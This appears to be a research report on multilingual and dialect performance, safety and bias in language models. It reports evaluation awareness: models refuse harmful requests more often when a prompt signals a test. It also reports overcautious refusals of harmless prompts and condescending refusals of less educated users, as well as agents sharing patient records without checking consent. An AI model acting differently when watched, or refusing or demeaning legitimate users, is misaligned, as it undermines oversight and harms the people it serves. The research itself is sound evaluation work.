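Global rankings don't always hold for a single language. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes HELM Arabic, which combines seven Arabic tests of school subjects, grammar and safety. LLM-X, a model from the regional company Arabic.ai, came first with a mean score of 0.86, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.82 and GPT-5.1 at 0.81.

Arabic.ai's first place should be treated with caution because the company helped to develop the evaluation. Building a model for a region also doesn't guarantee a high score. Four versions of Jais, an older family of models made for Arabic, scored between 0.53 and 0.66. In India, GPT-5.2 leads a public ranking based on users' votes in more than 20 languages. Still, the Arabic result shows that a buyer should include regional models in a comparison, even if they're absent from English leaderboards.

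Differences within a language can be larger than differences between languages. Slovenian researchers prepared a common-sense test in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of Cerkno, a town in western Slovenia. Each question has two options, and the last two columns below use the same correction for guessing as before.

| Model | Standard | Cerkno | Standard, corrected | Cerkno, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
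| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 88.6% | 99.6% | 77.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 90.0% | 53.2% | 80.0% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.0% | 53.6% | 74.0% | 7.2% |

Stanford HAI says several leading models lost close to half their accuracy in the Slovenian dialect. This understates the loss for Mistral and Llama, because a score of 53% on two-option questions is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They had almost no usable understanding of the dialect, which could not be predicted from their scores in standard Slovenian. GPT-5 lost much less accuracy, which suggests that more capable models can handle unfamiliar spelling and vocabulary. All three models now have successors.

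Cerkno is an extreme case, since few people write the dialect and those who speak it can usually switch to the standard language. Speakers of many Arabic or Hindi dialects cannot switch as easily if they never learned to write the standard form well.

### Why the estimates differ

The gap ranges from one point to nearly eighty, depending on the test. Much of this variation comes from the tests using different tasks.

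Multiple-choice tests can understate a gap because they let a model recognise an answer it could not have written. Tests that require a model to produce text are harder to pass without the ability being tested. On *DeepSEA*'s translation task, which scores errors from 0 (best) to 25, the best models scored about 2.4 in high-resource languages and 3.5 in low-resource ones. Two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 17.6 and 14.8 in the low-resource languages. Much larger models showed the same divide between understanding and writing in Kamtapuri. Multiple choice can also exaggerate a gap, as it did in Janeiro and colleagues' Spanish experiment, where the wording of the options caused most of the difference.

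Translated questions measure whether abilities carry over from English, while local questions also measure knowledge of a place. Scale AI had native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese write more than 1,000 questions that require reasoning about their languages and cultures. None of the models tested, which date from 2025, got more than half right, though the company had kept only questions that at least three of five leading models failed. Translating the mathematics questions into English helped considerably, but translating the questions about culture made almost no difference, which means that the models lacked the knowledge in English too. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) takes a similar approach to India, with questions in 12 languages from experts in ten areas of knowledge.

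Bad translation can make a gap look wider than it is. LILT's *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance* tested three models in five languages on GAIA, a test of agents. The models scored an average of 20.7 points higher on a version that people had corrected and adapted to each culture than on a machine-translated one. LILT, which sells translation, treats the whole difference as measurement error. That is probably an overestimate, because replacing foreign references with familiar ones may also have made the tasks easier. But Caciolai and colleagues also attributed a third of their gap to translation, so a gap of ten or twenty points on a machine-translated agent test needs to be checked for translation errors before it is attributed to the model.

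Results depend as much on the model's age and size as on the test. On LILT's coding tasks, which native speakers wrote in ten languages, GPT-5.4 completed 31.9% and its successor GPT-5.5 completed 63.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 57.2%, and Opus 5 completed 73.7%. Because each language has its own tasks, these averages can't show a gap between languages, but they show how quickly a result can become outdated. A study of GPT-4o is now useful mainly for understanding the causes of gaps.

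The scoring rule can also shrink or magnify the same gap. Suppose an agent completes a task 90% of the time in English and 80% of the time in Amharic. Caciolai and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and for independent attempts the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)³,

or 99.9% in English and 99.2% in Amharic. The gap has almost vanished. On its customer-service tests, LILT requires success in all four attempts, which has a chance of p⁴, or 66% in English and 41% in Amharic. The gap is now 25 points. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent tends to fail the same tasks again, so actual scores would differ less. The stricter rule is closer to what a clinic needs, because a patient whose appointment disappears doesn't get the best of three attempts.

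A model can have a small gap between languages and still serve their speakers poorly. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested how well models understood source material in English and 16 other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score, 0.489, and the largest average gap, 0.101. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a gap of 0.063 but a lower English score. If one model scores 90% in English and 80% in Amharic, and another scores 78% and 76%, the first gives Amharic speakers better answers even though its gap is larger. The clinic should compare scores in Amharic first and gaps second.

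### What the scores leave out about use

Test makers prefer languages and texts with clear right answers. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled spelling and a recognised standard, which ruled out Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two scripts. They included Arabic, but only the formal written variety that hardly anyone speaks at home. Many people mix languages, spell by ear or type in Latin letters when they write to a chatbot, and this kind of selection excludes such text. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results, but a clinic using a chatbot can't require that of its patients.

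The test conditions are also more favourable than ordinary use. Anthropic again used the maximum effort setting, and the questions contain all the relevant information, whereas a patient may mention the important symptom late in the conversation or not at all. A benchmark doesn't measure whether the model would have asked about that symptom, or whether the patient understood the reply and took the right dose.

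## Whether safeguards hold in other languages

A chatbot that answers Amharic speakers' medical questions well must also avoid giving them dangerous answers. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and often add filters. When these safeguards fail, a model can help with something harmful, or it can refuse a harmless question and leave a patient without an answer. Anthropic's harm tests cover seven well-resourced languages, so most of the evidence about other languages comes from government bodies and academic researchers.

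### A joint test by government institutes

The largest comparison with human graders in every language comes from government bodies in eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes started with 699 prompts, some harmful and some innocent, and produced more than 6,000 new translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's rules.

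A third model graded every answer, and people checked its grades. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. According to the human grades, one model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers across the languages and the other 73.7%. The institutes did not disclose which model got which score. Results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results, and the languages that lagged included Japanese and Mandarin as well as Swahili. Safeguards against attempts to get around a model's rules were the weakest of the five kinds, especially outside English.

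With 699 prompts, the margin of error for one language is about 3 points, so a gap of ten points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it might come from other differences between the tests. The Cantonese team used only 148 prompts, and 100 of them concerned intellectual property, where safeguards were strongest. Each language also had its own annotators, sometimes only one, and a strict annotator can make a model look unsafe. In one case, a French annotator rejected an answer much like one the English annotator had accepted. Still, the institutes attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

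On privacy prompts, the share of acceptable answers was about 8% lower in English than in the best other language for one model, and about 14% lower for the other. The smaller difference could be due to chance, because with 148 prompts the margin of error for the gap would be about 9 points if both scores were near 80%. Picking the best of nine languages also exaggerates the gap. The larger difference is less likely to be due to chance. English answers often began with a warning and then gave the requested help.

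The institutes ran the full test only once per language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese had given consistent results. The findings are also old. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarised them in February, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute published a full report in June, well before the 2026 version. The findings are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often current models fail.

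### What went wrong in the answers

Warnings followed by harmful content were common outside English too. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes labelled a request illegal or unethical and then gave partial instructions for it.

The models also often replied in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. One model wrote more than 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts in English. Such an answer can be safe but useless to someone who reads only Telugu.

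The two models produced invented or meaningless text more often in Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. When asked in Telugu whether a named man was someone's biological parent, one model produced incoherent Telugu and then English paragraphs about the actress Reese Witherspoon. Annotators marked many Telugu answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, so a low rate of harmful answers can reflect a poor grasp of the language. The Canadian team responsible for Telugu argued that a model that hasn't been rigorously tested in a language should usually say that it does not understand, which the two models rarely did.

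Some differences were subtler. The Farsi annotator compared 496 pairs of answers and found 21 in which the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. When asked about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model advised English speakers to avoid contact and report the activity, but advised Farsi speakers to talk to the neighbour. Some differences also went uncounted under the grading rules. One English answer strongly condemned denying girls an education, while the Farsi answer passed despite saying only that girls could benefit from one.

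When the models refused, they usually gave reasons or suggested a legal alternative in every language, but the Farsi explanations were less helpful than the English ones. English refusals tended to begin with "I cannot", while Farsi ones often began with an explanation and sometimes never included an explicit no. The annotators suggest this is because a flat refusal can seem rude in Farsi, and they noticed similar indirectness in French, Japanese and Korean.

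### Why grading is itself an evidence gap

Automatic graders struggle to recognise indirect refusals. The model judge in the joint exercise missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, and it missed a Swahili refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a safety test in Kazakh, uses a simpler search for typical refusal phrases and acknowledges that this may count polite or idiomatic refusals as compliance.

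The judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was between 6% and 9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less for the other four languages, which included Swahili. The judge did worse in Japanese than in Swahili even though Japanese has much more text, so the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to whether a judge will work in it.

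An overall rate of disagreement can also hide the errors that matter most. The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 400 prompts, excluding the attempts to get around a model's rules.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
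| Acceptable answers, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge never flagged an answer that people had accepted, and its verdicts on acceptability matched theirs 90% and 95% of the time for the two models. But it missed about half of the first model's harmful answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. Agreement was high despite these misses because most answers were harmless.

A judge that misses more harmful answers in one language than in another can hide a performance gap between them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 20% in Japanese, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in English and 50% in Japanese. The measured rates would be 9% and 10%, so a developer would see almost no difference even though the true rate is twice as high in Japanese.

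Human graders are an imperfect standard too. Four Korean reviewers disagreed with one another on several answers, and some changed their minds when they looked again. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have influenced their own grades. If so, independent graders would have disagreed with the judge more often.

Researchers who use language models as judges often don't check how well they work in the languages being judged. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention such judges. Only 33 used a judge in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known correct answers in at least one language, but that language was sometimes English. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German,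 Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

Eight of the 33 papers reported no direct check of the judge, and three of those graded answers in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Ten papers relied on GPT models alone. No paper covered an indigenous language of the Americas or the Pacific, and the only languages from Sub-Saharan Africa were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. The search missed work published outside the archive, so these counts describe common practice in one research community. Results from the studies that did test judges in small languages are concerning. Fu and Liu, for example, measured how consistent a judge's verdicts were across 25 languages. Consistency averaged about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

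### What newer tests found

Some later studies found much larger gaps than the joint exercise did. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well in most of the 23 languages. The models seem to register that a request is harmful but often fail to refuse it. For developers, strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing may be easier than teaching a model about harm again in each language. But the models studied included Qwen2.5 7B, which is small and no longer current.

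Commercial models show a less regular pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 315 requests in ten languages. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok models did worst in English, giving unsafe answers 22.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed signs of incomprehension, so that doesn't explain the result.

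Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models at several settings for randomness, making 61 configurations. Of these, 22 failed more often in English than in any other language. The 22 represent fewer separate models, and 16 of them were versions of Grok. The pattern appeared again on a second set of prompts. The researchers have no firm explanation for it, but it refutes the assumption that English is always the safest language.

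The evaluators also asked every question ten times and found that answers varied more between attempts in low-resource languages. A single run, as in the joint exercise, is therefore least informative in the languages with the least other evidence. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. One turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is a harmless request. Such errors accounted for some of the most extreme results but very little of the overall variation. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed closely with people, but native speakers checked it in only three of the nine other languages. For the rest, including Swahili and Javanese, the evaluators relied on Google Translate.

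*AfriGuard*, the test in ten African languages, also found that models refused unsafe prompts more often when the prompts were translated into English. In some cases, refusal rates were higher in Amharic and Swahili than in the other African languages. Part of the gap between English and African languages may come from the program used to detect refusals. The researchers' own program found more refusals in African languages than a standard one did, possibly because it could read longer answers without cutting them off.

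Test results may also overstate how often models refuse harmful requests in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four open models in six languages. The odds of a model refusing a harmful request were 2.4 to 3.5 times as high when the prompt described an evaluation as when it described ordinary use. At those odds, a model that refuses half of such requests in ordinary use would refuse 70% to 78% of them under evaluation. Real tests are seldom this explicit, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

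### Refusals of harmless questions

For the clinic in Addis Ababa, a model that refuses too often could be as much of a problem as one that refuses too rarely. The best evidence on medical questions is reassuring. *HealMed* (2026) measured how often four commercial models refused to answer medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *HealMed* did not count vague answers or referrals to a doctor as refusals if they contained any useful information, so the rate of unhelpful answers could be higher.

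Open-weight models refuse far more. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested three of them on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The shares they refused on safety grounds included:

| Language | Apertus | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 25.0% | 6.5% |
| Basque | 22.1% | 22.0% | 13.5% |
| Bengali | 5.2% | 20.8% | 44.3% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Czech | 7.0% | 11.3% | 47.9% |

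Llama refused Amharic speakers about four times as often as Chinese speakers, while Olmo refused them less often. A clinic can't guess from the language alone which model will be overcautious. The test prompts were designed to be confusing, so a patient asking about a rash would probably be refused less often.

Safety training in many languages nearly eliminated refusals of harmless prompts. Afterward, neither Apertus nor Llama refused any of the harmless Amharic prompts. Refusals in Basque fell to zero in Apertus and 4.9% in Llama, even though the training did not include Basque. Fewer refusals could just mean that a model has become more compliant, so developers also need to measure how often it refuses harmful requests.

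The size and age of a model also seem to affect how often it refuses harmless prompts. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, the small Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused about 22% to 33% in most languages, and GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates.

### Agents that act on a request

The government institutes then tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two unnamed models on 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information, using simulated tools in nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task or completed an ordinary one without causing harm. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%.

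These rates are much lower than in the earlier exercise, but they reflect competence as well as safety. An agent also failed the test if it couldn't finish a harmless task because a tool broke, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended this way. English was slightly ahead overall, but only because of the larger model. With 156 tasks and one run, the margin of error for a score near 50% is 8 points, which is too wide to rank most of the languages.

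The Korean team compared 239 pairs of results. The agent passed only in English in 50 of them and only in Korean in 9, an imbalance far too large to be chance. The agents asked for clarification or confirmation more often in English and tended to go ahead without asking in Korean.

In Farsi, agents often left harmful tasks half finished. The annotators concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than more careful, because they struggled to use the translated tools. The annotators expect the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A developer who improves a model's ability in a language therefore has to test its safeguards in that language again.

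When tested in Swahili, even the safer of the two models sometimes agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

Grading was also harder. Two model judges' verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both judges were stricter in Mandarin. Some of the rise in disagreement may be because the institutes kept the judges' verdicts separate from the annotators' main worksheet this time, but the tasks were also more ambiguous.

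### Severe risks in more languages

Developers' tests for the most severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, are even more concentrated in English. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The brief sets out how the industry might extend these tests to other languages. It also states that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English and, where it does, covers only a handful of well-resourced ones. Before the brief, researchers mostly had to infer this from costs and test results.

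The brief proposes tiers of coverage, because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth. A few priority languages would get full testing, a second group basic testing, and low-resource languages a minimum safety standard and some research funding. Developers would test the model and the finished product separately, since a failure could come from the model or from the filters around it, and each needs a different fix.

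The Forum also wants these tests to measure how much further a dangerous person could get with the model than without it. That requires a separate baseline for each language, because a web search in Hausa may turn up much less than one in English. Few people have both the language skills and the technical expertise to write and grade such tests, and security rules limit who may see the questions. The brief describes good practice but does not commit any company to it or report which companies follow it.

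Its advice on grading also applies to ordinary safety tests. Developers should report results by language instead of as a single score, and check a model judge separately in each language before relying on it. This check takes many graded answers. If nurses at the clinic graded 400 Amharic answers and found 5% of them harmful, they would have only 20 harmful answers to test a judge on. A judge that caught half of those could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

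## Experiments that change only who the user appears to be

A chatbot may give different answers to two people who write in the same language, and comparing languages can't reveal this. Researchers therefore use matched prompts that differ only in one cue about a person. The cue may describe the user or someone the model has to judge, such as a patient or a job applicant.

In one prompt from *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks for a yes or no answer on whether to see a doctor. A note at the start, of the kind a chatbot keeps in its memory, gives the user's name as Tyrone. A matching prompt gives a name more common among white Americans. The symptom, the wording of the question, the model and its settings stay the same, so if the advice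 differs consistently, the name must be the cause, even though race has no bearing on whether this person needs a doctor.

A single pair proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose researchers run 1,000 pairs. The model recommends a doctor to both users in 780 pairs and to neither in 160. In 40 pairs it recommends one only to the first user, and in 20 only to the second, so the rates are 82% and 80%. With b = 40, c = 20 and n = 1,000, the margin of error for the difference is

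1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 1.5 points. The two-point difference is therefore unlikely to be chance. If the researchers had given each user a separate set of questions, the margin would have been 3.4 points, and they could not have told the difference from chance.

### Dialect and judgements about people

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns African American English. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect, such as "they be feelin too real", with translations into standard American English, such as "they feel too real". They put each version into a prompt about the kind of person who would say it and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

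GPT-4 and 11 older model versions linked African American English with more negative words and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the dialect's speakers and 62.1% of other defendants. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the dialect's speakers and 22.8% of the others. But when Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, the words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured most were all positive. They concluded that training on human ratings had hidden the models' prejudice without removing it.

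Courts don't convict people on the basis of a tweet, and all of these models are obsolete, but newer models still make similar associations. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, most differences were small to moderate. One of the largest was in how articulate the tweet seemed, with the standard version scoring 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations higher. When the models rated both versions side by side, as a program ranking job applicants might, the gaps widened, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

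More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven of these dialects. All ten linked dialect writers with negative adjectives and made stereotypical choices for them, such as jobs requiring less education. The test format may have inflated this effect. The models had to send one writer to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to one hiring farmworkers, so even a slight bias could decide every case, whereas a real employer can interview both applicants or neither.

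Telling a model outright that a text was in dialect increased the bias in the German experiment. It also did so for two of the three models in the side-by-side ratings of American tweets. Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming a race reduced the bias. Developers may have trained their models to avoid negative statements about races but not about dialects.

The evidence for Nigerian varieties of English is weaker. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each in four kinds of English, and asked about the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. When the speaker was a prospective tenant, negative words were about 20% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin than after standard American English, and less likely after Nigerian Standard English. But the effects were only modestly larger than those of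 a trivial change, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

Changing the instructions helps some models and not others. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), giving Claude Haiku a role to play cut the gap in its bias scores by two thirds, but doing the same did not help Llama 3.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened Llama's gap.

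### Decisions that depend on facts

The dialect experiments gave the models almost no information except the dialect. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested what happens when a model also has relevant facts. He took American consumers' complaints about financial companies and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, to suggest writers of different ages, education, income and location. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third system called Jev then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Priest fixed his hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 new complaints.

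Styles that suggested older, college-educated or better-off writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changing the facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as changing the style. Priest didn't test African American English, so his result doesn't refute Hofmann and colleagues. But it suggests that a model's associations with a way of writing may have little effect on its decisions when the model has better information.

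Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, while the gap between groups was at most 0.5 percentage points. Most of the variation in Jev's scores came from chance differences in wording, which model did the rewriting, and the order of the options. An audit would miss these arbitrary differences if it reported only group averages, and would exaggerate the bias if it counted every changed decision as discrimination.

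Some of the changed decisions may have been correct, because some rewrites may have changed a fact that mattered. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One judged that 3.3% of the sample had changed such a fact, and the other judged that 11.7% had. But decisions also varied among rewrites that passed both checks. Putting every complaint into one plain style before the decision removed about 90% of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and income. The same step reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

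### Accuracy in dialect and in less fluent English

A model can also misunderstand a dialect without being biased against its speakers. Researchers can measure this by rewriting an existing test in dialect and keeping the answers the same. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) automates the rewriting with grammar rules drawn from linguistic research and checked by native speakers. A model's results on the rewritten tests predicted its results on tests that people had translated into dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) applied such rules to newer tests and found that accuracy dropped most in Singapore English, whose grammar differs most from the American standard.

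Automatic rules can produce sentences that nobody would write. *EnDive* (2025) gives the example of "All eels are fishs", which Multi-VALUE produced as Indian English. EnDive's own version was "All eels are fish only". A drop in accuracy on sentences like the first might measure how well a model handles garbled text rather than dialect. Still, the large drops in the Slovenian dialect of Cerkno show that genuine dialect can lower a model's accuracy too.

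People writing in a second language face a related problem. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 versions of real requests for writing help, which varied in fluency. The least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. The models copied weak vocabulary and poor organisation from the prompts, though not misspellings. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor may therefore get back a draft with some of the same weaknesses.

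### Users who describe themselves

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English and country. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's declines were too small to be statistically significant. Only Claude refused more often:

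| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.6% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Claude sometimes told users that a question seemed beyond their life experience, even though it answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users.

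The user's country alone mattered less. For highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama showed almost no significant differences. Claude did worse for Iranian users, but it did better for Chinese users than when it was given no biography. Performance dropped more when a foreign user also had little education.

Later experiments have mostly changed the design instead of repeating it, so they can't show whether current Claude models still behave this way. Their results are mixed. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in the style of invented characters. Nine of the 14 characters with the worst results had not finished high school, and four were elderly. But *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested models on questions about drug side effects and found that GPT-4o did worse for highly educated users. A medical version of Llama was also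 less accurate for people with postgraduate degrees, and more accurate for people with little education or unstable housing.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in dialect on two small open-weight models. Users who said they were Black got more refusals. Instructions in African American or Singapore English got fewer refusals than those in standard English, though the answers were also less guarded on sensitive subjects. Researchers who tested only stated identities would have concluded that the models were too cautious with these users, while those who tested only dialect would have concluded that the models were not cautious enough.

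### Names and ChatGPT

OpenAI ran the largest study of names, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users and generated new answers to them, replacing the user's name with names that suggest a sex and one of four American racial groups. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

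The researchers used GPT-4o to judge GPT-4o mini's answers and found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or general quality by the user's apparent sex or race. They also used it to look for pairs of answers that would reinforce a harmful stereotype. For example, when asked for project ideas with an ambiguous abbreviation, the model might suggest education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man. Such pairs also arise by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype. After this correction, the overall rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in all six models. The highest rate for a single task was over 2%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. Later training had reduced these stereotypes to between a third and a twelfth of their earlier rate.

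The company studied its own product and used its own model as the judge. But people's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with the judge's (a correlation of 0.86), and models from Meta and Anthropic did no better as judges. Agreement was much weaker for stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34), so the low rates for race are less certain. The human checks covered stereotypes and style, not accuracy. A rate just below 0.1% could still mean almost 1,000 stereotyped answers per million.

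The effect of names is still small. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2, asking for medical, legal and salary advice. The advice was usually nearly the same whether the name suggested a Black or a white user.

### Patients and care records

In medical experiments, researchers usually vary the patient's identity, not the user's. In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the description of the patient's background. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations about six to seven times as often as other patients. Patients with high incomes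 got more advanced scans. All nine models showed these patterns, and no clinical guideline justified them.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found less uniform results. Qwen recommended less pain medication for women but recommended transferring uninsured patients more often. Recommendations differed less often by education than by sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

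The way a patient writes can also affect a model's advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the gender, style or format of clinical cases and gave them to both models and clinicians. Changes to gender and style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. The comparison with clinicians helps because an emotional or uncertain message may contain real clinical information, and rewording can hide a symptom. If clinicians give the same advice for both versions, the model is less likely to have been responding to something medically important.

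*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also compared models with clinicians. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a patient needed a visit was 95.3% at baseline and 73.6% when the messages used colourful language. MedGemma, Google's medical model, lost only 2.4 points on average from changes in tone, and in three comparisons it did better than at baseline. However, the researchers changed the tone in only two of their collections of cases, while the baseline also included cases from other collections. Some of GPT-4o's 22-point drop may therefore be due to harder cases. A 2026 test of GPT-4o is also weak evidence about current models.

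Care records provide the clearest null result. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the sex in records of 617 older people in London and had models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences on any measure. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health and downplayed women's needs more often. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, an article on bias in mental health technology, cites a case from the study in which Gemma plainly described a man's cognitive decline and fracture risk, but presented the same problems in a woman as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. A social worker who relied on that summary might offer the woman less help. Both models date from 2024, and Google has since replaced this version of Gemma. Since Llama avoided the problem, other models can too, but a council would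 have to test the one it plans to use.

These null results deserve attention because the published record may overrepresent findings of bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender found bias. Researchers who find no difference may be less likely to publish, and a study that measures many outcomes is likely to find a difference in at least one.

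### How well a cue represents a group

A matched prompt shows the effect of a cue, which may not be the effect of belonging to a group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this directly by signalling the same race in four ways. They also asked the models to guess the user's race, and counted how often each model recognised a Black user:

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of race | 99.3% | 99.4% |
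| First name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

The ranges for first names come from three different lists. If GPT-5.2 seldom connects a name with a race, treating different names equally is weak evidence of how it treats people whose race it has identified. But a model can treat dialect speakers differently without identifying their race. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed that a dialect speaker was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers.

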